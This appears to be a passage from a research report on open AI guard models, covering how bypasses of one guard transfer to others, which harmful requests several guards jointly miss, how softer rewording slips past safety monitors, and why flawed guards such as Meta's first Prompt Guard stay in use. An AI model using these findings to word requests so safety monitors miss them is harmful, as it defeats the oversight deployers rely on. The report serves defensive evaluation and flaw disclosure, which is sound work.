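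### HiddenLayer's claim about reuse

Schulz and Yeung (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, say in *EchoGram* that an attacker who finds one bypass of the type they studied could reuse it on multiple platforms, "from enterprise chatbots to government AI deployments". Their reason is that many guards are trained on similar data.

HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it benefits if companies worry about their existing guards. That is a reason to look closely at its evidence, but not to dismiss it. The company also says it found the same type of weakness in an older version of its own classifier.

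The claim that one bypass works on every application is credible when the applications run the same checkpoint with the same settings, because identical copies give the same verdict on the same input. The published evidence that a bypass transfers between different guards is much thinner. Schulz and Yeung show that a bypass of the smallest Qwen3Guard model also affected a larger one, but they give examples rather than a transfer rate. Both models come from the same maker and family, so this is little evidence that a bypass of Qwen3Guard would work on Llama Guard.

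It also doesn't show the same bypass working on several companies' live applications. HiddenLayer demonstrated a bypass against GPT-4o, but through its own internal interface. In the reach model's terms, HiddenLayer has good grounds for saying that s matters, some evidence that t is above zero within a family of guards, and no measurement of a in real applications.

### Looking for real incidents

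There appears to be no public record of an attacker using the same bypass of an open guard model against several deployers. Each known case matches only part of that description.

The best-known flaw in an open guard is probably the one a researcher reported in Meta's Prompt Guard in July 2024. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in its AI incident database, classes the flaw as a hazard because no one had reported actual harm. An AI system writes these classifications. It labelled one of the news articles in the entry an incident because the researcher had shown the guard failing, but that article also described a demonstration rather than an attack on a deployer.

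A case involving Microsoft comes closer. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group called Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services could do and resold access. Microsoft's complaint alleges that the group stole keys from multiple customers, bypassed Microsoft's safeguards and generated thousands of harmful images. Microsoft runs the same filtering system for these customers, who can adjust how strict it is. If the allegations are true, one set of tools worked through several customers' accounts.

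But Microsoft's filter is closed, and the group needed stolen keys as well as a way past the filter. The keys gave it direct access to Microsoft's service, so the case doesn't show one bypass working through several companies' own chatbots. It still shows that criminals will package a way around AI safeguards and sell it to people who couldn't have built it themselves.

Attackers also copy each other's work. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that at least four actors copied one text meant to mislead AI malware analysis word for word into nine more scripts, although the best techniques of this type worked in only about 35% of test runs. Malware analysis tools are not guard models, but attackers who reuse text against these tools could easily do the same against guard models.

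The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. When a bypass works, the guard records the message as safe, so a deployer might never notice. A deployer that did notice would see only its own logs, so it couldn't tell whether the same text had worked elsewhere. A more reassuring explanation is that attackers rarely need to bypass a guard. Biasini found no sophisticated attempts in the logs to trick the models, because simple requests usually worked.

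Better reporting of flaws would help settle the question. *Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for shared infrastructure to pass reports of AI flaws to everyone they may affect, because jailbreaks and other flaws can carry over from one provider to another. For open guards, those reports would have to reach both the platforms that host the weights and the deployers that downloaded them.

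## How far a weakness carries from one guard to another

In the reach model above, a bypass for one guard does much more damage if it also works on the others. If ten guards all have the same weaknesses, a market with all ten could be nearly as fragile as a market with one. Guards might have the same weaknesses because they share, for example, starting weights or training examples. Guards that share neither can also miss the same requests, because some requests are hard for any classifier.

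### Ingredients that guards have in common

Eleven of the 14 guards that Harsh and colleagues compared are generative language models fine-tuned to classify text. Three are based on Meta's Llama models, three on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the other five each come from a different family. If all eleven were used equally, the effective number of guards would be 11 counted by name but about 5.3 counted by family.

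Turning a language model into a guard may change very little of it. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025), the company built the guard from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by training an add-on for two parts of each attention layer. Given the model's dimensions, the add-on has about 3.4 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model's 8 billion. Llama Guard 3 8B also starts from Llama 3.1 8B, so both guards got most of their knowledge of language from the same pretraining. NVIDIA's older Aegis guards are even more closely related to Meta's guards, because NVIDIA fine-tuned them from Llama Guard itself.

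Training data also passes from one guard to the next. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes how Meta made Llama Guard 4 by removing most of the specialised sub-networks from a new base model, Llama 4 Scout. Meta then trained it on data from two Llama Guard 3 models, plus new multilingual and multi-image examples. A deployer that upgrades from version 3 to version 4 therefore gets a model with different weights, trained partly on the same examples.

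Sometimes one company's model labels the training data for another company's guard. NVIDIA used Mistral's Mixtral models to write some of the examples for its Nemotron guard, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to label them as safe or unsafe. If the Qwen model consistently mislabels some kind of example, NVIDIA's guard could learn the same mistake, even though it carries NVIDIA's name and is built on Meta's base model.

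Makers and researchers also use many of the same public tests. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests, appear in several of the studies below. Makers can fix the failures that these tests reveal, so the gaps that remain in every guard are probably ones the popular tests don't cover. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and check software, gives overlapping training text, shared base models and shared test suites as reasons why different vendor labels are weak evidence that models are independent.

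Outsiders can't always tell which models are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. These were general language models, but developers build guards from such models, so a guard could be related to other models without its users knowing.

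Guards with a common ancestor can still have different weaknesses. Nemotron Safety Guard and Llama Guard 4 both descend from Llama models, though from different generations. Nemotron's list of 23 hazards has separate entries for profanity and threats. Llama Guard 4's MLCommons-based list has no entry for profanity and includes threats only as an example of non-violent crime. In Harsh and colleagues' test, Nemotron caught 85% of the profanity and 61% of the threats, while Llama Guard 4 caught 12% and 21%. Evidently, different hazard lists can give guards with related bases different weaknesses. Likewise, guards with unrelated bases but the same list may be weak on the same subjects.

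### How often guards agree

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guards of about the same size on 308,308 sentences from the web. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two guards agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
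| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |

The version of MD-Judge in this test started from Mistral 7B, so the two guards that agreed most have different base models. Stranisci and colleagues link the split to the guards' hazard lists. Among sentences that four older filters all let through, 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were for privacy or intellectual property, while 75% of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the way a text represents groups.

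Two guards with a low kappa can still make some of the same mistakes, because kappa measures agreement on verdicts overall. All three guards flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people: 38% against 22% for Llama Guard, 48% against 33% for MD-Judge and 68% against 44% for Qwen3Guard. These rates are for sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. In a smaller sample, human annotators would have kept 91% of the content that the guards flagged, although they were asked whether to remove it from training data, not whether to block it in a chat. Replacing Llama Guard with either of the others would probably not reduce false alarms about transgender people.

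### Subjects that most guards handle badly

Harsh and colleagues' results by category show which subjects guards across the market handle poorly. On average, the 14 guards caught 78% of content about suicide and self-harm and 71% of violent content, but only 43% of threats. The best guard on threats caught 73% of them.

Harsh and colleagues don't report how often two guards missed the same item, but their figures imply a minimum. Llama Guard 4 missed 79.5% of the threats and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 88.6%. These rates add up to 168%, so at least 68% of the threats must have gotten past both. When two guards are both this weak on a subject, they miss many of the same items whether or not their errors are related.

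Other pairs complement each other much better. EthicalEye, a small classifier, caught 92% of profanity but only 19% of violence, while Llama Guard 4 caught 12% of profanity and 81% of violence. An application that blocked whatever either one flagged would have missed at most 8% of the profanity and 19% of the violence. It would also have blocked the harmless items that EthicalEye wrongly flagged, which were nearly half of the total.

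*Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guards against the rules of particular platforms and finds that scores vary widely by subject. On Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. F1 combines the share of violations a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. An average of 0.273 means few of the guards can have done well on identity misrepresentation, so a platform worried about fake identities would gain little by choosing among them.

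### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new and the rest came from public collections. The guard with the best overall score, Qwen3Guard 8B, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. All nine guards for which Young gives this comparison did worse on the new prompts.

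The size of the drop is misleading for some guards because the two sets mix harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that calls almost everything safe will score much better on the public set, even if it detects harm equally badly in both. The last two columns below, calculated from Young's totals, correct for this. They are ranges because he doesn't say how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each guard labelled correctly.

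| Guard | Public prompts, all | New prompts, all | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
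| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop mostly disappears once the harmless prompts are removed, because it missed nearly four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. The top three guards, which have unrelated bases (Qwen, Mistral and Granite), did get worse at catching harmful prompts. Each fell from catching more than 80% of them to catching half or fewer. Among the six guards in the table, the best caught about four times as many harmful prompts as the worst on the public set, but only about twice as many on the new one.

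Young suggests that the makers may have trained their guards on the public prompts or on very similar ones, but says he can't prove it. The new prompts may instead be harder. There are only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and they were written for the study, possibly in styles that he expected to succeed.

Young also counted 291 prompts on which at least seven of the ten guards failed. That is about twice the roughly 140 expected if the guards had failed independently at the miss rates he reports for harmful prompts. Part of the excess could come from related guards in the sample, which has three from the Llama Guard line, two versions of ShieldGemma and two of Granite Guardian. Prompts that were hard for every guard could also explain some of it.

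### Inputs tuned to one model

Inputs optimised against one particular model seem to transfer to others much less often. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) gave Llama Guard 2 texts that they had altered to fool four small toxicity classifiers. They counted a transfer when Llama Guard 2 labelled the original correctly and the altered version wrongly.

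| Texts | Transfer rate, all texts | Transfer rate, toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minority groups) | 8–15% | 31–42% |
| Jigsaw (human-written comments) | 2–3% | 19–26% |

The transfer rate for toxic texts matters most, because a guard should block them. On ToxiGen, that rate is high enough to be a concern. The Jigsaw rate is lower, but it is weak evidence of Llama Guard 2's resistance. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments before they were altered, since its hazard list doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. The altered texts came from a pool with 583 toxic comments, so the Jigsaw rate for toxic texts is probably based on fewer than 40 cases.

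When Furniturewala and Zubiaga tuned texts directly against Llama Guard 2, using ToxiGen statements, 80% of the attempts succeeded. Llama Guard 2 was therefore easy to fool, but mostly with inputs made for it. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a sharper contrast for images altered to cause false alarms. These images worked 75.6–85.9% of the time on the guard they targeted and 0.7–3.7% of the time on others. The researchers attribute the gap to the guards' different image-processing components.

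Training gives a guard a boundary between inputs it labels safe and inputs it labels unsafe. The boundary's exact position depends on millions or billions of weights and is somewhat arbitrary in places. Tuning an input against one guard often means finding a place where a small change crosses that guard's boundary. Another guard, with different weights, is unlikely to have its boundary in exactly the same place, so the same change may not change that guard's label.

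Guards can also share gaps in training coverage. If no training set contains a certain kind of harmful request, many guards may label it safe, even if nobody has tuned the request to get past them. A guard's users can therefore be fairly well protected from bypasses made for other guards and still have the same coverage gaps as everyone else.

These results are all for fairly distant models. The small classifiers in Furniturewala and Zubiaga's test have little in common with Llama Guard 2. A high transfer rate seems most likely between close relatives, such as Llama Guard 3 8B and Nemotron Safety Guard, but there appear to be no published transfer rates for such pairs.

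### Requests that several guards miss

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on joint misses. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, varying how openly each version stated the harm. The protected model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, refused 344 of the requests in the bluntest wording but answered them in a softer one. These 344 matter most to a deployer because only the guard can prevent a harmful answer to the softer wording.

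Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. This is fairer than comparing the guards at their default settings, because no guard can score better just by flagging more prompts. At those thresholds, Llama Guard 3 let through 321 of the 344 requests, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153.

Karne then combined the guards with each other and with three monitors that read the protected model's internal activity. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The best pair still let through 108 requests. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard therefore let through at least 108 together, compared with about 79 if their failures had been independent.

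These counts also give a rough minimum for the transfer rate. Of the 153 requests that got past gpt-oss-safeguard, at least 108 (71%) also got past WildGuard. Of the 245 that got past Qwen3Guard, at least 222 (91%) also got past Llama Guard 3, because Llama Guard 3 caught only 23 of all 344 requests. These rates are far higher than those for tuned inputs. Llama Guard 3's rate is high mainly because it misses almost everything in this test, so the rate doesn't imply any special similarity to Qwen3Guard.

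Adding a second guard helped less than the number of requests both guards missed would suggest, because it also added false alarms. The pair that let through 108 requests wrongly flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 when its threshold was loosened to give the same rate of false alarms. Under a shared 1% limit on false alarms, no pair that blocked whatever either member flagged did better than the best single monitor. All seven monitors together let through 184 requests under that limit, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

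Karne thinks this happens because the guards and the protected model all treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so a change in wording affects them in the same direction. Results from further training support this. Qwen3Guard at first caught 24% of the requests that the model would answer. After Karne trained it on examples that varied the wording but kept the intent fixed, it caught 89%, measured on requests it hadn't seen in training, and it also improved on other benchmarks. The weakness was therefore largely a gap in training coverage that the guard's maker could have closed.

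### Calculating joint failure

The joint miss rate of two guards depends on how often each one fails and on how closely their failures go together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two guards' miss rates on the same set of inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the joint miss rate if the misses are independent, and the second is the amount the correlation adds, or subtracts if ρ is negative.

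In the earlier example, two guards each miss 20% of harmful inputs, and both miss the same 12%. The formula gives 12% when ρ is 0.5, because the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the square root is 0.16, and the second term is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. Adding the second guard still reduces the miss rate from 20% to 12%, but a deployer who assumed independence would have expected 4%.

In Karne's counts, WildGuard missed 51% of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 44%. At least 31% got past both, which gives a ρ of at least 0.34 by the same formula.

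A low ρ can be misleading when one guard is much better than the other. If one misses 5% of inputs and the other misses 50%, ρ can't exceed about 0.23. At that maximum, the weaker guard misses every input that the stronger one misses, so adding the weaker guard would catch nothing new. Reporting the joint miss rate and both individual rates is therefore safer than reporting ρ alone.

Two guards can be similarly accurate whether or not they share weaknesses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) compares ways of checking an AI agent's actions, and three of the language models it tested as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Judges that are each wrong about 15% of the time could make all their mistakes on the same cases or on entirely different ones.

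### The same topics or the same inputs

Two guards can have trouble with the same topics without failing on the same inputs. Suppose somebody tests two guards on 20 harmful topics, using prompts tailored to each guard, and both fail on the same 10 topics. If the second guard would still catch every prompt that beat the first, the transfer rate is zero, and an attacker would need a separate bypass for each guard.

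Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers often confuse these two measurements, and acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper did too. The formula above holds only when both guards receive the same input. They also distinguish a third quantity, how often an attack gets through when several safeguards run together in one application. Neither of the first two measurements predicts it reliably.

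This distinction matters a great deal in a market where many deployers share guards. If different guards fail on the same inputs, one bypass works against applications that use any of them. If they fail on the same topics but not the same inputs, a determined attacker could probably get the same harmful content past each guard, but would have to do new work each time. That work may not deter someone attacking a single bank, but it is a real obstacle for someone who wants to attack hundreds of companies with one text.

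Even when safeguards are tested on the same inputs, a high correlation between them doesn't always indicate a shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a stack of seven safeguards, including one guard model, on 800 shared prompts. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed everything to the protected model. The paper recommends also running the same prompts with no safeguard, which makes cases like this obvious.

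### Hard requests and shared flaws

Two guards can fail together more often than independence predicts even if their flaws are unrelated, because some requests are harder for both. Suppose each guard misses 5% of the easy half of a test's requests and 55% of the hard half, and the guards fail independently within each half. Each misses 30% overall, so multiplying their overall miss rates predicts that both will miss 9% of requests. Both miss about 15%, and the whole difference comes from the mix of easy and hard requests.

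Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate the difficulty of the topics from flaws the safeguards share. They attacked a model on 100 harmful topics, first without safeguards and then with each of the seven in place, and repeated the whole procedure three times. Two runs with no safeguard succeeded on much the same topics, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation between any two safeguards was at most 0.026 higher, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from noise.

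Adjusting for how often attacks on each topic succeeded against the unprotected model lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171 among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. Topic difficulty explained 71% of the association. On a second protected model, which refused far more requests, it explained only 34%. The 71% figure comes from one model under one kind of attack, and the share may be quite different elsewhere.

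The result is also only indirect evidence about guards. The 15 pairs consisted of other safeguards, such as filters on unusual text and detectors that read the protected model's internal activity. The stack had only one guard model, so the experiment could not test whether Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* also could not separate joint failures caused by difficult cases from those caused by weaknesses the checks shared.

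Researchers have much more data on joint errors for general language models than for guard models. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

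The 60% figure can't be applied directly to guards. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, so it is informative when two models choose the same one. A guard judging a harmful request can give only one wrong answer, "safe", so two guards that are both wrong always agree. The useful measure for guards is how often both miss the same request. Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy is still a concern, because if it holds for guards, the best products from different companies could become more alike as they improve.

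Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed similar data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and showed how much the measured excess correlation depends on the baseline. Earlier studies had mainly adjusted for each model's overall accuracy. When Jo and colleagues also adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

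The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation. The similarity among OpenAI's models appeared only when they added other companies' models. If all the models in a sample are closely related, a question they all get wrong just looks like a hard question. In the same way, testing only Llama-based guards could make a flaw inherited from Llama look like a set of hard prompts. To show that the prompts aren't hard for every guard, the test would need to include guards from other families that catch them.

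A deployer who wants to know whether one request could get past two guards doesn't need this adjustment, because a request that both miss gets through whatever the reason. The reason matters for fixing the problem. Moving some applications to a guard from another family should help if the guards share an inherited flaw, but it will do very little if the request is hard for every current guard. In that case, the guards' makers need better training data.

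A researcher could learn much more by giving the same harmful requests to guards from several families, including close relatives, with every threshold set to produce the same rate of false alarms. This experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Some requests would test ordinary gaps in coverage, and others would be tuned against one of the guards. If the researcher released each guard's verdict on each request, others could calculate joint miss rates and transfer rates for every pair of guards, and choose their own baseline for deciding how much of the overlap in misses to attribute to the difficulty of the requests.

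## How long known weaknesses stay in use

When a guard's maker fixes a weakness, the fix protects only the applications that switch to the new version. The best-documented case is Prompt Guard, Meta's detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### Prompt Guard from release to replacement

Meta created the Hugging Face page for Prompt Guard on July 21, 2024. Eight days later, a security researcher publicly reported a bypass that worked almost every time. According to SC Media, Meta had acknowledged the report and was working on a fix. Mindgard's *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025) records that an AI security company later told Meta, in March 2025, that attackers could evade the classifier or badly reduce its accuracy. The company published its findings two days later. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 (Hugging Face, 2025).

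| Date | Event | Days since first public bypass |
|---|---|---|
| July 29, 2024 | Researcher publishes the first bypass | 0 |
| March 13, 2025 | Mindgard publishes its notice | 227 |
| April 29, 2025 | Meta releases Prompt Guard 2 | 274 |
| September 9, 2026 | Hugging Face shows 4,494,080 downloads of the first version | 772 |

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 less than seven weeks after Mindgard's notice. But Meta had known about a bypass since July 2024, so nine months is probably the fairer measure of the delay. Meta now tells developers on its site to migrate to Prompt Guard 2, though the first version is still available for download.

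### What the download figure proves

The 4,494,080 downloads Hugging Face recorded cover roughly one month. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, even if the request retrieves only information about the file. A server that already has the guard can therefore add to the count by checking for a newer copy.

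The total averages about 150,000 requests a day. A program making one request per second would add about 2.6 million a month, so two such programs could account for all of it.

The figure shows that software was still requesting the first version in large numbers 16 months after Meta released a replacement, but it doesn't measure how many applications were using that version to screen real users' messages.

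In May 2026, the page for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the smaller of the two new models, showed only 7,722 downloads in a month. That isn't a fair measure of how many deployers have upgraded, because the natural replacement for the first version is the larger 86M model. Meta could probably find out more, because Hugging Face sells organisations anonymised request logs for their own models and offers counts of unique downloaders.

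### What the second version changed

Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on more data, including attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. It added a penalty during training to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text, and changed how the model splits text into tokens, to resist inputs designed to exploit that step. Meta's own tests show a large improvement:

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2, 86M | Version 2, 22M |
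|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| AUC, English | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Attacks prevented in AgentDojo at a 3% loss of usefulness | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On that measure the first version looked nearly as good as the second. But some harmless prompts got very high scores, so a deployer who could accept only 1% false alarms had to set a threshold that missed almost four fifths of the attacks. (Meta's 2024 figure of 97.5% for the first version came from a different test, so it isn't comparable.)

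AgentDojo tests whether planted instructions can hijack an AI agent. Neither AgentDojo nor Meta's private jailbreak benchmark shows whether the bypasses reported in 2024 and 2025 still work. Meta warns that attackers may develop new ways past Prompt Guard 2. Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025) describes how researchers at the e-commerce company Trendyol got past LlamaFirewall, a toolkit that Meta released with Prompt Guard 2, as SecurityWeek reported.

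The second version also drops the "injection" label, which covered text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, and looks only for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. Meta found the injection category too broad to be useful. But Meta's earlier example of an injection, an order to recommend one product over all others, doesn't explicitly override anything. A shop whose agent reads product pages written by sellers might want to catch such orders, which would be some reason to keep the old version.

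### Why a guard is hard to patch

Maintainers of software libraries usually publish bug fixes under the same package name, so update tools can pick them up. Meta published Prompt Guard 2 under a new name, with a new licence to accept, so code that requests the old name will keep getting the old weights. Meta could have put the new weights under the old name, but that would have changed the guard's verdicts without warning and broken applications that used the "injection" label.

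Deployers also pin models, meaning they specify one exact revision so that they run the same model they tested. The deployment instructions in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a guide to a newer Meta model, call for an "immutable revision". Pinning is good practice because it protects deployers from unexpected or malicious changes, but it also keeps out repairs.

Makers have even less control over copies of their models. An account called Niansuh has uploaded the files of Meta's first Prompt Guard under its own name, and one called hipocap has done the same with the small version of Prompt Guard 2. The hipocap copy, listed as Hugging Face's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, had 282 downloads in a month. Meta can't update either copy. It also can't recall the first Prompt Guard from deployers, because the licence lets Meta end the agreement only if they break the terms.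 The same licence provides the weights "as is", with no duty to fix them.

Even a deployer who wants to upgrade can break an application by doing so. Meta calls Prompt Guard 2 a drop-in replacement, but the new model never returns the label "jailbreak", so an application that blocks messages with that label will block nothing unless its code is changed too. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* says the published files use only the generic names LABEL_0 and LABEL_1, so developers have to know which one means "malicious".

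An application that switches to a new guard may also need to reset its blocking threshold. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 harmless messages a day and has set its threshold so that the old guard wrongly blocks 1% of them. If the new guard wrongly blocks 3% at the same threshold, the shop will block 2,000 more harmless messages a day. It can avoid this by testing the new guard on its own traffic before switching, but the old guard and its known flaw stay in use during the testing.

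Fixes to a guard model don't carry over to versions already fine-tuned from it. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M vi*, by MinhNghia, is a Vietnamese version of Meta's guard. If Meta fixes the original, MinhNghia will have to fine-tune the fixed model, and users of the Vietnamese version will then have to switch to the result. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on each application's own data, so deployers who follow this advice most closely will have the most work to do when Meta releases a fix.

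Retraining may also fail to remove the flaw. A guard has no single faulty line of code that its maker can correct and show to be fixed, as programmers often can with ordinary software. The maker can add the reported bypass and similar examples to the training data and test the guard on new variants, but a good score shows only that it catches most of the variants tested. Qwen3Guard improved greatly when Karne retrained it, but it still missed 11% of the requests that the protected model would answer.

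### Whether any register tracks these flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each security flaw in ordinary software a public identifier, and companies use security tools to look for affected components in their own systems. Neither Prompt Guard bypass appears to have a CVE identifier. No other register seems to reliably assign identifiers to flaws in the weights of guard models and notify the people who run those models.

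Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a vulnerability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that misclassifies a manipulated input is only applying its parameters as trained, and that the failure belongs to the application that didn't detect the input. It makes one possible exception, for weights that somebody deliberately poisoned during training.

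This argument works poorly for guards. A guard is the part of the application that is supposed to detect manipulated inputs, so blaming the application instead of the model still means blaming the guard. NVIDIA also asks whether an identifier would help users find and fix a problem in a particular model. For Prompt Guard it could have, because the affected checkpoint is known and a newer one exists. NVIDIA's objection is stronger against issuing an identifier for every bypass, since anyone with the weights can look for more. Issuing one identifier per checkpoint, when a replacement becomes available, would avoid that problem.

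*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of its design. The CVE Program has been more cautious. In January 2025, its AI working group was still clarifying terms and setting limits on when to assign identifiers (CVE Program, 2025). The group has since drafted a playbook that covers prompt injection, but the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* also record its view that most issues arise in applications, not in the models themselves. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) considered it unclear whether the programme was ready for AI flaws.

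The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) issues its own identifiers and now covers open-weight generative models. Llama Guard qualifies because it generates its verdict as text. Prompt Guard only outputs labels, so it would probably have to qualify under another category, such as developer tools.

FLARE-AI, a reporting service from July 2026, comes closest to filling the gap. A person who finds a flaw can use one form to prepare a report for several developers, security agencies and incident databases, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. One recipient, the CERT Coordination Center, can issue CVE identifiers and publish notes for vendors, integrators and users, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. The service is much like the shared infrastructure that Longpre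 and colleagues called for.

Even a good report may not reach everyone who runs the guard. At a forum that month, a speaker from the software company Red Hat said it was still hard to connect a flaw in an upstream component with the products that contain it (CVE Program, 2026). Meta may be better placed to warn Prompt Guard's users directly, using the details it collects from people who request the weights.

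### Who maintains Llama Guard and ShieldGemma

Meta released Llama Guard 4 on April 29, 2025, the same day as Prompt Guard 2. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still called it the company's latest safeguard model in 2026. Llama Guard 4 can replace the 8-billion- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, but Meta suggests keeping the 1-billion-parameter version for uses such as small devices. Deployers who need a guard that small therefore have no newer Llama Guard to move to.

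In August 2026, Meta released the open model Muse Glimmer under a new brand and a new Hugging Face account, apparently without a new guard. Attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded 28.4% of the time in a version of AgentDojo, so people who build agents with it still have a reason to run a detector.

Google's last new guard dates from spring 2025. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a model that moderates images, so despite its name it doesn't replace Google's text guard from July 2024. Google's documentation page *ShieldGemma*, last updated in January 2026, lists these two generations, and Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* listed the same two in July. The text guard still runs on Gemma 2, although Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

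Meta and Google publish the official weights for these guards, but neither seems to name a maintenance team or promise fixes by any date. Meta invites people to report vulnerabilities in Prompt Guard and says it will look to include improvements in future versions. A deployer can't tell from the lack of a new release whether either company has abandoned its guard or is following a slow release schedule.

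Some projects do announce that maintenance has ended. The maintainers of LLM Guard, a toolkit unrelated to Meta's Llama Guard, made its code repository read-only on July 9, 2026. Ben points out in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on a competing vendor's blog, that the toolkit still installs normally. So a new user could adopt it without noticing that nobody maintains it.

### Repair by the hosting company

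A platform that hosts a guard can avoid many of these problems. Its customers all use the copy it runs, so when it replaces the weights, everyone gets the repair at once, including customers who never heard about the flaw. It can also test thresholds on a lot of traffic before switching, or add another check in front of the guard while waiting for a better model.

The benefit depends on how quickly the platform acts. Suppose 100 deployers run their own copies of a flawed guard. Half upgrade 30 days after a fix becomes available, and a quarter upgrade after 200 days. The rest still haven't upgraded after 500 days, which is about how long Prompt Guard 2 had been out by September 2026. By then, each application has spent an average of 190 days exposed to a flaw that had a fix. If the same deployers all used one platform, their average exposure would be shorter only if the platform upgraded in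 less than 190 days.

Some platforms appear to upgrade slowly, judging by the versions they named in 2026. The Llama Guard 2 filter in Databricks' legacy gateway was two generations behind Meta's latest. Customers have to move to the newer gateway themselves, a migration much like the one Prompt Guard's users face. OpenRouter still had a page for Meta's Llama Guard 2 8B in May 2026, though that doesn't show that anyone was using the model.

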